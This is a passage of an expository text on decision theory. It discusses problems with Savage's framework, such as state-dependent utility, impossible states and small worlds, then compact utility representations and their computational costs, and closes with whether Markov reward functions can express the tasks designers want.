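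The husband can now imagine that his wife gets this treatment, and compare a bet that pays $100 if the operation would have succeeded with one that pays $100 if the coin lands heads. She lives whether or not the operation would have succeeded, so the money is worth the same to him in either case. He should therefore be indifferent between the bets if he gives the operation an even chance of success.

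This makes Savage's reply much easier to understand, but nobody could settle the bet, because if the wife got the imaginary treatment, nobody would learn whether the operation would have saved her. Karni concedes that he must rely on what people say they would choose, and he cites Savage's view that such questions are suitable when the theory is a standard for checking one's decisions. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that the problem has a solution even when the agent has no influence over which state occurs, but that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices, which supports Karni's concession.

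Gaifman and Liu raise a similar problem with a more ordinary example. A traveller who could have taken the train goes to the airport and finds that the flight has been cancelled. "Arrived by plane at a certain time" is a possible outcome if the flight leaves as usual, but Gaifman and Liu call it logically impossible, given the laws of physics, if the flight is cancelled. A constant act with this outcome would have to yield it in both states.

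A defender of Savage might say that the act only has to yield something equally good, such as a lift in a friend's car. Gaifman and Liu describe Savage's outcomes similarly, as concrete events stripped of everything except their value to the agent. But to identify outcomes by their value, a modeller must already know how much the agent likes planes and cars, which Savage wanted to derive from her preferences.

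Gaifman and Liu object that a cook would have to consider a miracle that turns five good eggs and a rotten one into a six-egg omelet, and take it seriously enough to weigh it against ordinary breakfasts. They accept that he could imagine the miracle, and they do not object to hypothetical choices in general, since every decision theory uses them.

### Why fine outcomes conflict with constant acts

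Adding detail to an outcome can reduce the number of states in which it could occur. "Arrived" is possible whether or not the flight leaves, but "arrived by plane" is possible only if it does. The details that philosophers add to save expected utility theory cause even more trouble, because they often mention the agent's other options or the risk she took.

The outcome that explained Allais's choices was "nothing, after passing up a certain 100 million". If this description implies that the agent gambled, no act can yield the outcome in every state, because an act that yields nothing in every state is not a gamble. Similarly, "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss" cannot be the outcome of a constant act, because a toss that gives Abbie the treat however the coin lands is not fair.

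The modeller could describe the outcome without mentioning the gamble, as getting nothing when the agent could have had 100 million for certain. She could then get this outcome in every state, by choosing a certain nothing over a certain 100 million. But the all-acts assumption requires her to compare this constant act with every other act, including one that gives her 50 million for certain. If those two acts are her only options, she could not have had 100 million for certain, so the description is false.

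Maurice's ranking has the same difficulty. He is supposed to prefer staying at home when he could have visited Rome to staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He could never choose between these, because a choice between two ways of staying at home is not a choice between home and Rome. He may still have this preference, but it is not a disposition to choose one over the other.

Matters are worse if each outcome records the act that produced it. Suppose there are at least two states and two outcomes, and the agent must rank every function from states to outcomes. Each act must then have at least one outcome that names it and no other act, so there must be at least as many outcomes as acts. This is often impossible:

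1. If there are k outcomes, where k is a finite number, two states are enough to give k² acts, which is more than k. More states give even more acts.
2. If there are infinitely many outcomes, but no more than there are states, there are at least as many acts as there are sets of states. (For any two outcomes, each set of states has an act that yields one of them on that set and the other elsewhere.) Cantor proved that any set has more subsets than members, so there are more acts than states, and therefore more acts than outcomes.

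Adding outcomes to a finite space makes the shortage of outcomes worse, because the number of acts grows faster than the number of outcomes. With two states, two outcomes give four acts. Four outcomes, one for each of those acts, give 16 acts, and 16 outcomes give 256.

An infinite outcome space can contain a name for every act if there are more outcomes than states. With two states and one outcome for every whole number, for example, there are as many acts as outcomes. But the names cannot all be accurate. For any outcome x, one act yields x in every state and another yields x in one state and something else in the rest, and x can name at most one of them.

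Pettigrew's restatement of Buchak's theory avoids this problem because he attaches utilities to pairs of an outcome and an act, but does not ask the agent to rank every function from states to such pairs. Anyone who describes outcomes this finely must similarly limit which functions the agent has to rank. Gaifman and Liu's theorem needs only two constant acts, but this is not enough by itself, because the theorem still requires that any two acts can be combined into another. If the results are "£100 from the first bet" and "nothing from the second bet", the combined act yields results that name the wrong bet.

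### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes two tests for a framework, richness and austerity. A framework is rich if it includes every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about herself. It is austere if it includes only events she thinks are genuinely possible. The reason for both tests is that an agent is part of the world, so a model of her beliefs should cover her whole view of the world and nothing beyond it.

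Savage's framework is neither rich nor austere. The agent assigns no probabilities to her own acts, which rules out richness, and austerity fails because she must rank acts such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

Jeffrey and Bolker's framework does much better. It includes propositions about the agent's own acts. She may have to consider "it rains and there is a nuclear war" if she thinks that possible, but she does not have to consider an act that makes one depend on the other. Bolker thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events they feel cannot occur.

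One commenter on the post replies that Savage's framework can be made rich by stretching its terms. A state is whatever determines the outcome given the act, so it could include facts about the agent. But if a state includes the fact that she takes the bus, Savage's theory requires her to consider what walking would yield in that state. The stretched framework is richer because it adds more impossible combinations, which makes it even less austere.

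Another reader points out that an event can have probability zero and still happen. A physical constant might have any value in some range, and each exact value might have probability zero even though one of them is correct. This is a problem for Jeffrey and Bolker, whose theory treats "the dart lands exactly at 0.5" as a contradiction. The agent understands this proposition and need not think it impossible, so the richness test fails by its own definition.

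It is also unclear which sentences express propositions that an agent can consider. One reader imagines someone who wakes on seven days with no memory of the previous days, and each day chooses between two envelopes, one of which contains money. Which one it is depends on choices she has forgotten. If she always picks envelope 1, it contains the money only on the first day. If she therefore gives "the money is in envelope 1 today" a probability of 1/7 and switches to envelope 2, the money is in envelope 1 on six days out of seven. The reader concludes that the sentence has no probability. A defender of richness replies that the framework should include whatever degrees of belief the agent actually has, but that the modeller must first give "today" a precise meaning.

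Austerity also seems to rule out thinking about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing, and learns after each choice what both contained. Once she is certain that she chose room A, she can no longer consider choosing room B. The post's defence is that such thoughts are often about the future. "I should have chosen room B" may mean that she should choose the similar room next time.

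This defence works for lessons, but by the post's own account it does not cover every case. A reader asks about a version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor has put a large prize in a transparent box only if it predicted that the player would leave a further $1,000 untouched. A player who sees an empty box can no longer consider what she would do if it were full, so she may take the $1,000 and apply what she learns only next time. Under austerity, however, she could still choose a plan before looking, while she thought the box might be full.

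The kidney example is harder to answer. After the coin has landed heads and Ann has received the kidney, people still care whether Bob would have got it on tails, and not as a lesson for the next patient. They understand the proposition "Bob would have got the kidney on tails", so a rich framework must include it. An austere framework cannot include the coin's landing tails once they are certain that it landed heads. Bradley and Stefánsson's extension of Jeffrey's theory can represent what these people value, but only by keeping track of possibilities that did not occur, so the two tests conflict for agents who care about such things.

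### Logically impossible states

Savage assumed an ideal agent who is logically omniscient, meaning that she knows every logical consequence of what she knows. According to Gaifman and Liu, he noted that she would also know the answer to every mathematical question that can be decided. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed "a slightly more realistic personal probability" for people with limited powers of deduction.

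Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, shows why these limits cause trouble for Savage. Someone must choose between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, then it is not 1 in any logically consistent state, so in Savage's theory the box is a constant act that yields $200, and a rational agent must take it. Real people don't know the digit. To represent their uncertainty, the model needs a logically impossible state in which the digit is 1. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called such states "impossible possible worlds".

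Lipman sees three drawbacks to simply adding them to Savage's states. The first is the number of acts. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, Lipman puts the number of states at 100,000 or more, although only one is truly possible. An act that was a single amount of money becomes a list of at least 100,000 amounts, which is a strange demand on an agent whose reasoning is supposed to be limited. The second is that some of these states are hard to justify. If the box contains 200 × 1 dollars and the agent doesn't realise that this is $200, the model must include a state in which multiplication works differently.

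The third drawback is that Savage requires the agent to have sensible preferences given any event she might learn. Suppose there are three envelopes, and she learns that the first contains $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first. It isn't clear what a sensible preference between the envelopes would be. Savage suspected in 1967 that removing logical omniscience from his theory would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

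Lipman therefore starts with the truly possible states and the usual acts, and derives the impossible states from the agent's preferences. If she prefers $100 to the box, she must think that the box might be empty, so the representation includes a state in which it is. He considers only how her preferences respond to consistent information, so nobody has to ask her about the three envelopes. The states only describe her preferences, so the representation does not require someone who cannot work out a digit to reason about so many states.

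This approach uses fewer impossible states than adding them all at the start. But which state a theorist infers from a choice still depends on what the theorist thinks the agent doubts. For example, someone might refuse the box because she suspects the experimenter won't pay, as in Schipper's explanation of Ellsberg's choices.

Cozic (2005), in *Impossible states at work*, shows how an agent with impossible states can learn logic. Suppose there are four ordinary states, one for each combination of sunny or not and windy or not, each with probability 1/8. A fifth, impossible state has probability 1/2. In that state "it is sunny" is true, but "it is sunny or windy" is false. The agent then gives "sunny" a probability of 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/2 = 3/4, and "sunny or windy" a probability of only 3/8. When she learns that "sunny" implies "sunny or windy", she rules out the fifth state and updates in the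 ordinary way. "Sunny" now has probability 1/2 and "sunny or windy" 3/4, which is consistent with the implication.

Cozic extends this to choices by pairing each state of nature with what the agent thinks each act would yield there. For example, suppose someone has $1,000 and would have $600 after a disaster. She can buy $300 of cover at 10 cents per dollar, which would leave her with $970 if there is no disaster and $900 if there is. She knows the rate but cannot do the sum, and thinks the policy might leave her with only $550 if there is no disaster. If she judges each option by its worst result, she refuses the insurance, because $600 is better than $550. She uses the same rule as someone who can calculate, but applies it to a state in which the premium is miscalculated.

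A model that allowed every logical mistake would rule out very little, but the modeller can require some logic to hold even in impossible states. For example, if "or" keeps its usual meaning in every state, the agent cannot think "sunny" more probable than "sunny or windy", though she can still get the premium wrong.

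## Making large outcome spaces manageable

Impossible states, recorded menus and the results of decisions nobody took all make a model larger, but a model must be small enough for people to use. Savage's answer was the small world, which groups together the states and outcomes of a fuller model, the grand world. The Japanese commentary *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)* (園, 2000) quotes Savage at length and follows his construction through the example of Jones. Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money.

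It is natural to treat these as three definite outcomes. But Jones will enjoy a convertible much more if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country. He will wish he had kept the money if someone in his family falls ill, and he will be glad he spent it if prices rise sharply. Owning the convertible is therefore a gamble on facts that the simple model leaves out. Savage concluded that what people treat as outcomes in everyday decisions are usually acts in the grand world. He built a small world as follows:

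1. Divide the states of the grand world into groups. Each group is one small-world state.
2. Choose some grand-world acts, such as owning the convertible, and treat each as a small-world outcome.
3. A small-world act assigns one of these outcomes to each group. For example, a lottery ticket might give Jones the sedan if a certain number comes up and nothing otherwise.
4. To find what a small-world act yields in a grand-world state, find the group that contains the state, then see what the outcome assigned to that group would yield there.

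Jones prefers one small-world act to another exactly when he has the same preference between the corresponding grand-world acts, so preferences are the same in both models by definition. Probabilities may still differ. Savage called a small world a microcosm if it satisfies his seven postulates, every event has the same probability in it as in the grand world, and every outcome's utility equals its expected utility in the grand world. One of the postulates, P6, requires infinitely many states, so the omelet table is not a microcosm.

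### When the probabilities disagree

Suppose Jones thinks high inflation and stable prices are equally likely, and any cash prize would be worth three times as much to him if prices stayed stable. If $1,000 has a utility of 1 with high inflation and 3 with stable prices, a ticket that pays $1,000 only if inflation is high has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while one that pays $1,000 only if prices stay stable has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

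In a small world whose outcomes are amounts of cash, $1,000 has a single utility, so a theorist would wrongly conclude that Jones gives inflation a probability of 1/4. If the states also specify the results of enough coin tosses to satisfy P6, his preferences satisfy all seven postulates, so the theorist cannot detect the mistake from within the small world. This is another case of state-dependent utility, but here the modeller created the problem by treating cash that buys a lot and cash that buys little as the same outcome.

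Savage called a small world that satisfies the postulates a pseudo-microcosm, whether or not its probabilities are right. He thought people were unlikely to be misled by one with the wrong probabilities, but he admitted he had no practical test for detecting it. The probabilities are right if learning which small-world state is actual would not change the expected utility of any small-world outcome. Cash does not meet this condition, because news of inflation makes it less valuable. But a theorist needs to know Jones's utilities in the grand world to check the condition, and the point of the small world was to avoid describing them.

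Some small worlds violate Savage's postulates. If one small-world state is that Jones gets his holiday, he may prefer the convertible in that state and the sedan in every other state, which violates P3. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) argues more generally that Savage's axioms support maximising expected utility when the model includes every uncertainty, but do not by themselves support it in small worlds.

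Savage also knew that a cash prize is an opportunity to choose among many purchases. He suggested representing the prize by the best of these purchases, since a fuller analysis seemed unnecessary at first. But an agent who is uncertain about her future tastes may not know which purchase is best. Kreps later modeled such agents as having preferences over whole menus of options.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians apply Savage's theory everywhere, although Savage called applying it outside a small world "preposterous". Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, regards small worlds as frameworks that people construct to make judgements. On his view, an expected utility calculation is an argument by analogy, comparing someone's decision to a gambler's in a game of chance. The analogy can be bad, as it is for Jones's cash prizes, because a gambler's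 winnings are worth the same whichever number comes up.

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which someone whose awareness grows over time already has a small world adequate for a particular decision. Rival theories need such conditions too. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, replies to supporters of conviction narrative theory, according to which people use stories to make choices under deep uncertainty. He accuses them of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic theories for failing in the grand world but praise their own theory for how it handles small worlds.

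### What the sure-thing principle saves

P2, the sure-thing principle, also lets an agent simplify a decision by ignoring every state in which her options have the same outcome. In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) objects that people who follow Buchak's risk-weighted rule cannot rely on this simplification.

In Allais's urn, for example, an agent who satisfies P2 can choose between the safer and the riskier option without knowing what balls 12–100 pay, as long as both options pay the same on them. The cautious agent described earlier has to know the amount, because she takes the safer option if those balls pay 100 million and the riskier one if they pay nothing.

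The extra work of choosing without P2 grows with the number of separate contingencies. Suppose someone must plan a response to each of 20 possible emergencies, only one of which can happen, and has two options for each. With P2, she can make 20 separate comparisons. Without it, the best response to one emergency may depend on her plans for the others, so she may have to compare 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 complete plans.

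Buchak thinks that Briggs's arguments fail to show that her rule is irrational, but she accepts that they reveal some drawbacks. This seems right. Modellers have a good practical reason to assume P2, but its convenience does not show that people ought to ignore how their prospects are spread out.

### Beliefs about a grand world

If small worlds can mislead, a modeller might want to work with the grand world instead. Gilboa and colleagues note that this aim is unusual outside economics. In statistics and philosophy, a Bayesian is someone who has probabilistic beliefs and updates them on evidence. Economists often add that each state should settle everything that could matter. Gilboa and colleagues accept probabilities on a limited state space, especially when the agent has met similar problems before. They object only when the states cover everything relevant, because then there is no evidence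 to base the probabilities on.

Two coins illustrate the problem. An agent has tossed the first coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, but knows nothing about the second. Symmetry suggests a probability of 1/2 for heads on each coin, although only the first probability rests on evidence. The modeller could make the amount of evidence part of each state's description, but the agent would then need probabilities for a larger set of states, and the same question would arise about how much evidence supports those.

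Most decisions lack the symmetry that justifies giving each side of a coin a probability of 1/2. A Martian who has never heard of war on Earth, for example, has no good reason to give it a probability of 1/2. Gilboa and colleagues also mention the work involved, since a contract with n yes-or-no conditions has 2ⁿ states. They think it unreasonable to expect a rational agent to solve problems that the best computers can't solve, just as nobody expects such an agent to play chess perfectly.

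### Counting the numbers a utility function needs

Outcomes multiply in the same way as states. Suppose someone looking for a flat cares about 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a balcony or a lift. There are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 combinations. Judging one combination per second without stopping would take her about 34 years.

*Computational Social Choice* (Endriss, 2009) gives examples from group decisions. There are 120 ways to choose a committee of three from ten candidates, and about 6.7 × 10¹⁹⁸ ways to rank those committees. There are 9,765,625 ways to divide ten objects among five people.

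The simplest remedy is an additive utility function, which gives each feature a fixed value and adds the values up:

u(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀,

where xᵢ is 1 if the flat has feature i and 0 otherwise. This needs only 31 numbers. In exchange, the agent must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature the same probability. For example, a coin toss between a flat with both a balcony and a lift and a flat with neither must be exactly as good as a coin toss between a flat with only a balcony and one with only a lift. It follows that

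u(both) + u(neither) = u(balcony only) + u(lift only).

Someone who wants a pair of shoes cannot satisfy this condition. If having no shoes, only the left shoe and only the right shoe are all worth 0, the equation requires the pair to be worth 0 too. No additive function can rank the pair above the other three outcomes when those three are equally bad, so the failure does not depend on lotteries.

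The modeller can represent the shoes by giving each pair of features a number that is added to an outcome's utility when the outcome has both. Thirty features have 30 × 29/2 = 435 pairs, so the utility function now needs 31 + 435 = 466 numbers. The agent must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever, for every pair of features, both lotteries give the same probabilities of having both, neither, only the first and only the second.

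This excludes a cook who wants pancakes and needs flour, eggs and milk to make them. Consider two lotteries, each of which gives four sets of ingredients with equal probability:

- First lottery: only flour, only eggs, only milk, or all three
- Second lottery: nothing, flour and eggs, flour and milk, or eggs and milk

For any two ingredients, each lottery gives a 1/4 chance of both, a 1/4 chance of neither, and a 1/4 chance of each one alone. A utility function that includes only pairwise interactions must therefore give both lotteries the same expected utility. But the cook prefers the first lottery, because only the first can produce pancakes.

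Adding interactions among three features would solve this problem but require another 4,060 numbers. If the modeller includes every interaction, up to the one among all 30 features, the total is 2³⁰, as many as in a full table. In practice, most pairs of features probably don't interact. If only ten pairs do, and the modeller knows which, 41 numbers are enough.

### Goals with weights

The cook doesn't need thousands of numbers to explain what she wants. She has one goal, to have all three ingredients. Endriss describes languages in which agents state such goals directly. Each goal is a statement built from features with "and", "or" and "not", and has a weight. The utility of an outcome is the total weight of the goals it satisfies. Someone looking for a flat might list:

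- A balcony or a garden: 7
- Both a balcony and a garden: −2 (because of the upkeep)
- Not on the ground floor: 1

An upstairs flat with only a balcony is then worth 8, one with a balcony and a garden is worth 6, and a ground-floor flat with only a garden is worth 7.

A language's expressive power is the range of utility functions that it can describe. Endriss reports the following results, which he proved with Joel Uckelman and others:

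- Goals that mention only one feature, with or without "not", can describe all additive utility functions and no others.
- Goals that join features with "and", without using "or" or "not", can describe every utility function, and can do so in only one way.
- Goals without "not", if they all have positive weights, can describe exactly those utility functions that are never negative and never fall when an outcome gains a feature.

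Weighted goals that use only "and" can describe any utility function. The first goal is one that every outcome satisfies, and its weight is the utility of having no features. The weight of "balcony" is the utility of having only a balcony, minus this first weight. The weight of "balcony and lift" is the utility of having just those two features, minus the first weight and the weights of "balcony" and "lift". The same method gives the weights for larger and larger sets of features. Each step determines one weight, so there is exactly one solution. For the cook, every weight is 0 except that of "flour and eggs and milk".

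### Short and long descriptions

Two languages may describe the same utility functions at very different lengths. Language A is at least as succinct as language B if every description in B can be translated into A with its length growing no faster than some fixed power of the original length. Without such a condition, a modeller could call a language compact merely because a few convenient examples are short in it.

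Suppose someone assigns a utility of 1 to a completely empty flat and 0 to every other combination of features. With "not", a single goal can express this, namely "not the first feature, and not the second, and so on". Without "not", expressing it takes a goal for every possible set of features. With two features, a and b, the weights are 1 for the goal that every outcome satisfies, −1 for a, −1 for b, and 1 for "a and b". With 30 features there are more than a billion weights, all of them 1 or −1. No shorter list exists in this language, because each utility function has only one description there. So adding "not" doesn't let the language express any more utility functions, but it makes some descriptions much shorter.

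Endriss also reports that goals that use only "and" are as succinct as goals that use only "or" when "not" is available. Without "not", each of these languages can describe some utility functions much more briefly than the other. A language that lets agents combine "and", "or" and "not" freely is strictly more succinct than one that limits them to "and" and "not".

A full table is often the longest description. If someone values a flat by how many of 30 features it has, 30 goals with a weight of 1 each are enough, but the table needs an entry for every flat that has at least one feature.

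Computer programs can also describe utility functions very briefly. Straight-line programs carry out a fixed list of steps without loops. Endriss reports that if a simple computing machine can calculate a utility function in T steps, a straight-line program can represent it in a number of lines roughly proportional to T log T. This makes the function easier to store, but the modeller still has to work out what to ask the agent, since few people could state their preferences as a program.

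### Finding the best outcome

A short description may still be hard to use. An agent who has listed weighted goals can easily compare two flats by adding up the weights of the goals each one meets, but finding the best combination of features can be much harder.

Finding the best outcome is easy when utilities are additive, because the agent can include each feature with a positive weight and leave out the rest. It is also easy if every goal has a positive weight and none uses "not", because an outcome with every feature satisfies them all. Without these restrictions, deciding whether any outcome reaches a given utility is NP-complete, even if each goal combines at most two features. A proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

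The proof uses a problem already known to be this hard, which is to decide whether any outcome satisfies at least K of N conditions of the form "p or q". Each condition is turned into a goal "not p and not q" with a weight of −1, and a goal that every outcome satisfies is added with a weight of N. The utility of an outcome is then N minus the number of conditions it breaks, which is the number it satisfies. A quick way to decide whether any outcome has a utility of at least K would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

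The same difficulty affects the utility function with 466 numbers. Each "not p and not q" can be rewritten as 1 − p − q + pq, which uses only single features and a pair. With 30 features this hardly matters, because a computer can check all of the roughly one billion combinations. With 100 features, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. An additive utility function then needs 101 numbers and makes the best outcome easy to find. Adding a number for every pair raises the total to 5,051, which someone might conceivably provide, but no known method is guaranteed to find the best outcome in a reasonable time.

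### Priorities and conditional preferences

Weights require the agent to say how much each goal matters, and she may find it easier to rank her goals by priority. Endriss describes several ways to turn such a ranking into preferences between outcomes. One compares outcomes only by the most important goal each fails to meet, so a flat that fails one second-priority goal is as good as a flat that fails three. Another, called leximin, compares how many goals of each priority the outcomes meet, starting with the highest priority, so the flat that fails only one ranks higher. Neither method can describe preferences in which several minor goals together outweigh a major one.

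The agent can instead say what she prefers when everything else stays the same. Endriss notes that such statements seem close to how people think. A CP-net, short for "conditional preference network", organises these statements by recording which features each preference depends on. Suppose a traveller has three choices to make:

- **Transport.** She prefers the train to the plane.
- **Hotel.** If she takes the train, she prefers a central hotel. If she flies, she prefers a hotel at the airport.
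- **Luggage.** If her hotel is central, she prefers a small bag. If it is at the airport, she prefers a large one.

These five statements determine most of the ranking of all eight trips. Each line below is better than the lines under it:

1. Train, central hotel, small bag
2. Train, central hotel, large bag
3. Train, airport hotel, large bag
4. Train, airport hotel, small bag; or plane, airport hotel, large bag
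5. Plane, airport hotel, small bag
6. Plane, central hotel, small bag
7. Plane, central hotel, large bag

The statements do not rank the two trips on the fourth line. She prefers the train, but the hotel and luggage suit the flight and are wrong for the train, and she has not said how to weigh these considerations.

An agent can find the best trip in one pass through the features by choosing the best transport, then the best hotel for that transport, then the best bag for that hotel. This works for any CP-net without circular dependencies between features, provided that every combination is available.

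Comparing two trips is harder. To show that one is better, we have to reach it from the other by changing one feature at a time, and each change must be an improvement. To get from "plane, central hotel, small bag" to "train, airport hotel, large bag", we have to move the hotel to the airport first, which is an improvement while the traveller is flying, and then change the bag and the transport. If we changed the plane to the train first, we would reach the best trip of all and could not improve on it.

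With many features, the search may have to go through an enormous number of sequences. The comparison problem for CP-nets in general is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

It is easier to answer the weaker question of whether one trip can be ruled out as provably better than another. Suppose trips A and B have the same value for every feature that a given feature depends on, directly or indirectly, but A has a better value for that feature. If the CP-net has no cycles, B can't be shown to be better than A, because none of those earlier features can improve and then change back. So the traveller can tell at once that flying with a large bag is not provably better than taking the train with a small one, although she can't conclude that it is worse. This is often enough to list options in a sensible order.

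CP-nets are small only when most preferences depend on few features. If each of 30 features depends on at most two others, the agent needs at most 30 × 4 = 120 statements. If each depends on all the rest, she needs 30 × 2²⁹, or about 16 billion, which is far more than the number of outcomes. A CP-net also cannot record how much better one value is than another, so it does not determine preferences between lotteries. It cannot even include a judgement that breaks the tie on the fourth line, because its statements compare outcomes that differ in only one feature, and those two trips differ in more.

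### Rewards for each step

Choices made over time also create very large outcome spaces. In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems, an agent repeatedly observes the current state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. The agent's actions can change this state, whereas a state in Savage's theory is a fact outside the agent's control. A policy specifies an action for every state. The agent learns a policy that maximises its expected total reward, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ per step.

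With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, and about 10¹⁶ sequences of ten state-action pairs if any state can follow any other. Assigning a reward to each action in each state takes only 40 numbers. This kind of reward is called Markov because it does not depend on anything that happened before the current step.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks a designer can convey with a Markov reward function. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of histories. For each kind, they prove that there are environments and tasks for which no such function works.

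Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the designer wants the agent to use each action in exactly one state. The problem is easiest to see if the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Let xᵢ be the total discounted reward from taking action i in the first state, and yⱼ the total from taking action j in the second. The two acceptable policies have values x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones have values x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than the unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones must be optimal too.

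A sum of rewards is an additive utility function with steps in place of features, so it has the same problem here as it did with the pair of shoes. It cannot represent a designer who cares how the steps combine. Suppose an agent stays in one state and acts twice, and the designer prefers both "left, right" and "right, left" to both "left, left" and "right, right". If left earns reward l, right earns reward r, and γ is the discount factor, the two preferred histories have a combined value of (1 + γ)(l + r), and so do the other two. No choice of l and r can therefore rank both preferred histories above both of the others.

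Abel and colleagues also give a more natural example, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward can make the four policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" better than all others. They also prove that changing either how the environment responds to actions or how heavily the agent discounts the future still leaves some tasks inexpressible.

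### Testing whether a reward exists

A designer can find out whether a particular task has a suitable reward. For a set of acceptable policies, the method of Abel and colleagues works as follows:

1. List every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state and is not itself acceptable.
2. For each policy on either list, calculate how often the agent can expect to be in each state, with later visits discounted.
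3. The value of each policy is now a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same value, and every other listed policy to be worse by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, to make ε as large as possible. If the result is positive, the method has found a reward. Otherwise, none exists.

The method takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. But a complicated task may be a very long list of policies, so the designer's job may still be hard even when the calculation is quick. The reward must also be able to take any numerical value. If the designer can use only a fixed, finite set of values, the problem becomes NP-hard.

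Abel and colleagues tested random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting, and in nearly every setting Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore also occur outside specially constructed examples, although random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks designers care about.

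In another experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal without entering a fire. It slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The designer accepted only two very cautious policies, in which the agent never steps towards the fire and sometimes relies on a slip to make progress. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies when it was given rewards from the method above. When it was given the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different policies. That reward was just as compact but did not describe exactly what the designer wanted.

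The designer must also know the environment. Abel and colleagues show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Similarly, Jones's cash prizes had a clear value with inflation and a clear value without it, but no single value that was right in both cases.

### Richer rewards

If two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, they always receive the same rewards, so rewards can't express a preference between them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a counterexample of this kind from Abel and colleagues' paper. This failure seems harmless if the designer cares only about what happens, because they then have no reason to distinguish the two policies. But it matters to someone who cares what the agent would have done, as people care whether Bob would have received the kidney.

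*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also points out an assumption behind all three kinds of task, which is that the designer must state preferences and rewards in terms of the environment's own states. These states contain enough information to predict what will happen next, but that information may not be enough for evaluation. For example, an agent's position on a grid predicts where each move will take it, but does not show whether it has just changed direction.

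The modeller can therefore add the missing information to the state. On a grid with 100 squares and four directions of movement, specifying a reward for each direction in each square takes 400 numbers. If the state also records the direction of the previous move, it takes 1,600, and the modeller can reward the agent whenever it repeats that direction. Policies can then also depend on the previous move. Recording the entire history would let a reward represent any preference over histories that has a utility function, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length, and Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn such rewards.

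Another remedy is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that do not choose at random. (Policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches still receive the same rewards, so these have to be set aside.)

The two-state task shows why more than one reward can help. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it takes the first action, and ignore discounting. In each round of two steps, the acceptable policies earn 1, while the others earn 0 or 2. Maximising a single total cannot pick out the policies in the middle. The designer can instead add a second reward of −1 for the same action and require at least 1 per round from the first reward and at least −1 from the second. Only the acceptable policies meet both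 requirements. However, the agent must now satisfy two limits instead of maximising one number. The paper also does not give an algorithm for checking whether a given number of rewards is enough.

### The price of each simplification

The table compares these methods. The first five rows assume 30 yes-or-no features, and the last assumes ten states and four actions.

| Method | Judgements or numbers needed | Finding the best | Comparing two | A preference it cannot state |
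|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,073,741,824 | Search the table | Look up both | None |
| Additive utility | 31 | One pass | Add up values | Wanting both shoes or neither |
| All pairwise interactions | 466 | NP-hard in general | Add up values | Needing all three pancake ingredients |
| Weighted goals | One weight per goal | NP-hard in general | Add up weights | None, but some lists are enormous |
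| CP-net, at most two dependencies each | At most 120 | One pass if there are no circles | May need a long search | How much better one trip is than another |
| Markov reward | 40 | Polynomial time | Calculate both totals | Using each action in exactly one state |

The best method depends on which questions the modeller needs to answer as well as on what the agent cares about. A modeller who expects to choose among all possible combinations has a strong reason to prefer additive utilities or a CP-net, because both make the best outcome easy to find. Someone who only has to compare a few flats can use weighted goals with many interactions, since adding up the weights is quick.

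The modeller cannot fully check the independence conditions. An additive utility function might fit the agent's judgements of every flat but one and fail on the last because the agent especially likes it, so certainty would require all 1,073,741,824 judgements. The modeller therefore has to rely on knowledge of the subject and ask about the features most likely to interact, such as a parking space and a charging point for an electric car. Savage had the same problem with small worlds. He could say what made one reliable, but only someone who already knew a good deal about the grand world could tell whether Jones's money was worth the same in every state.
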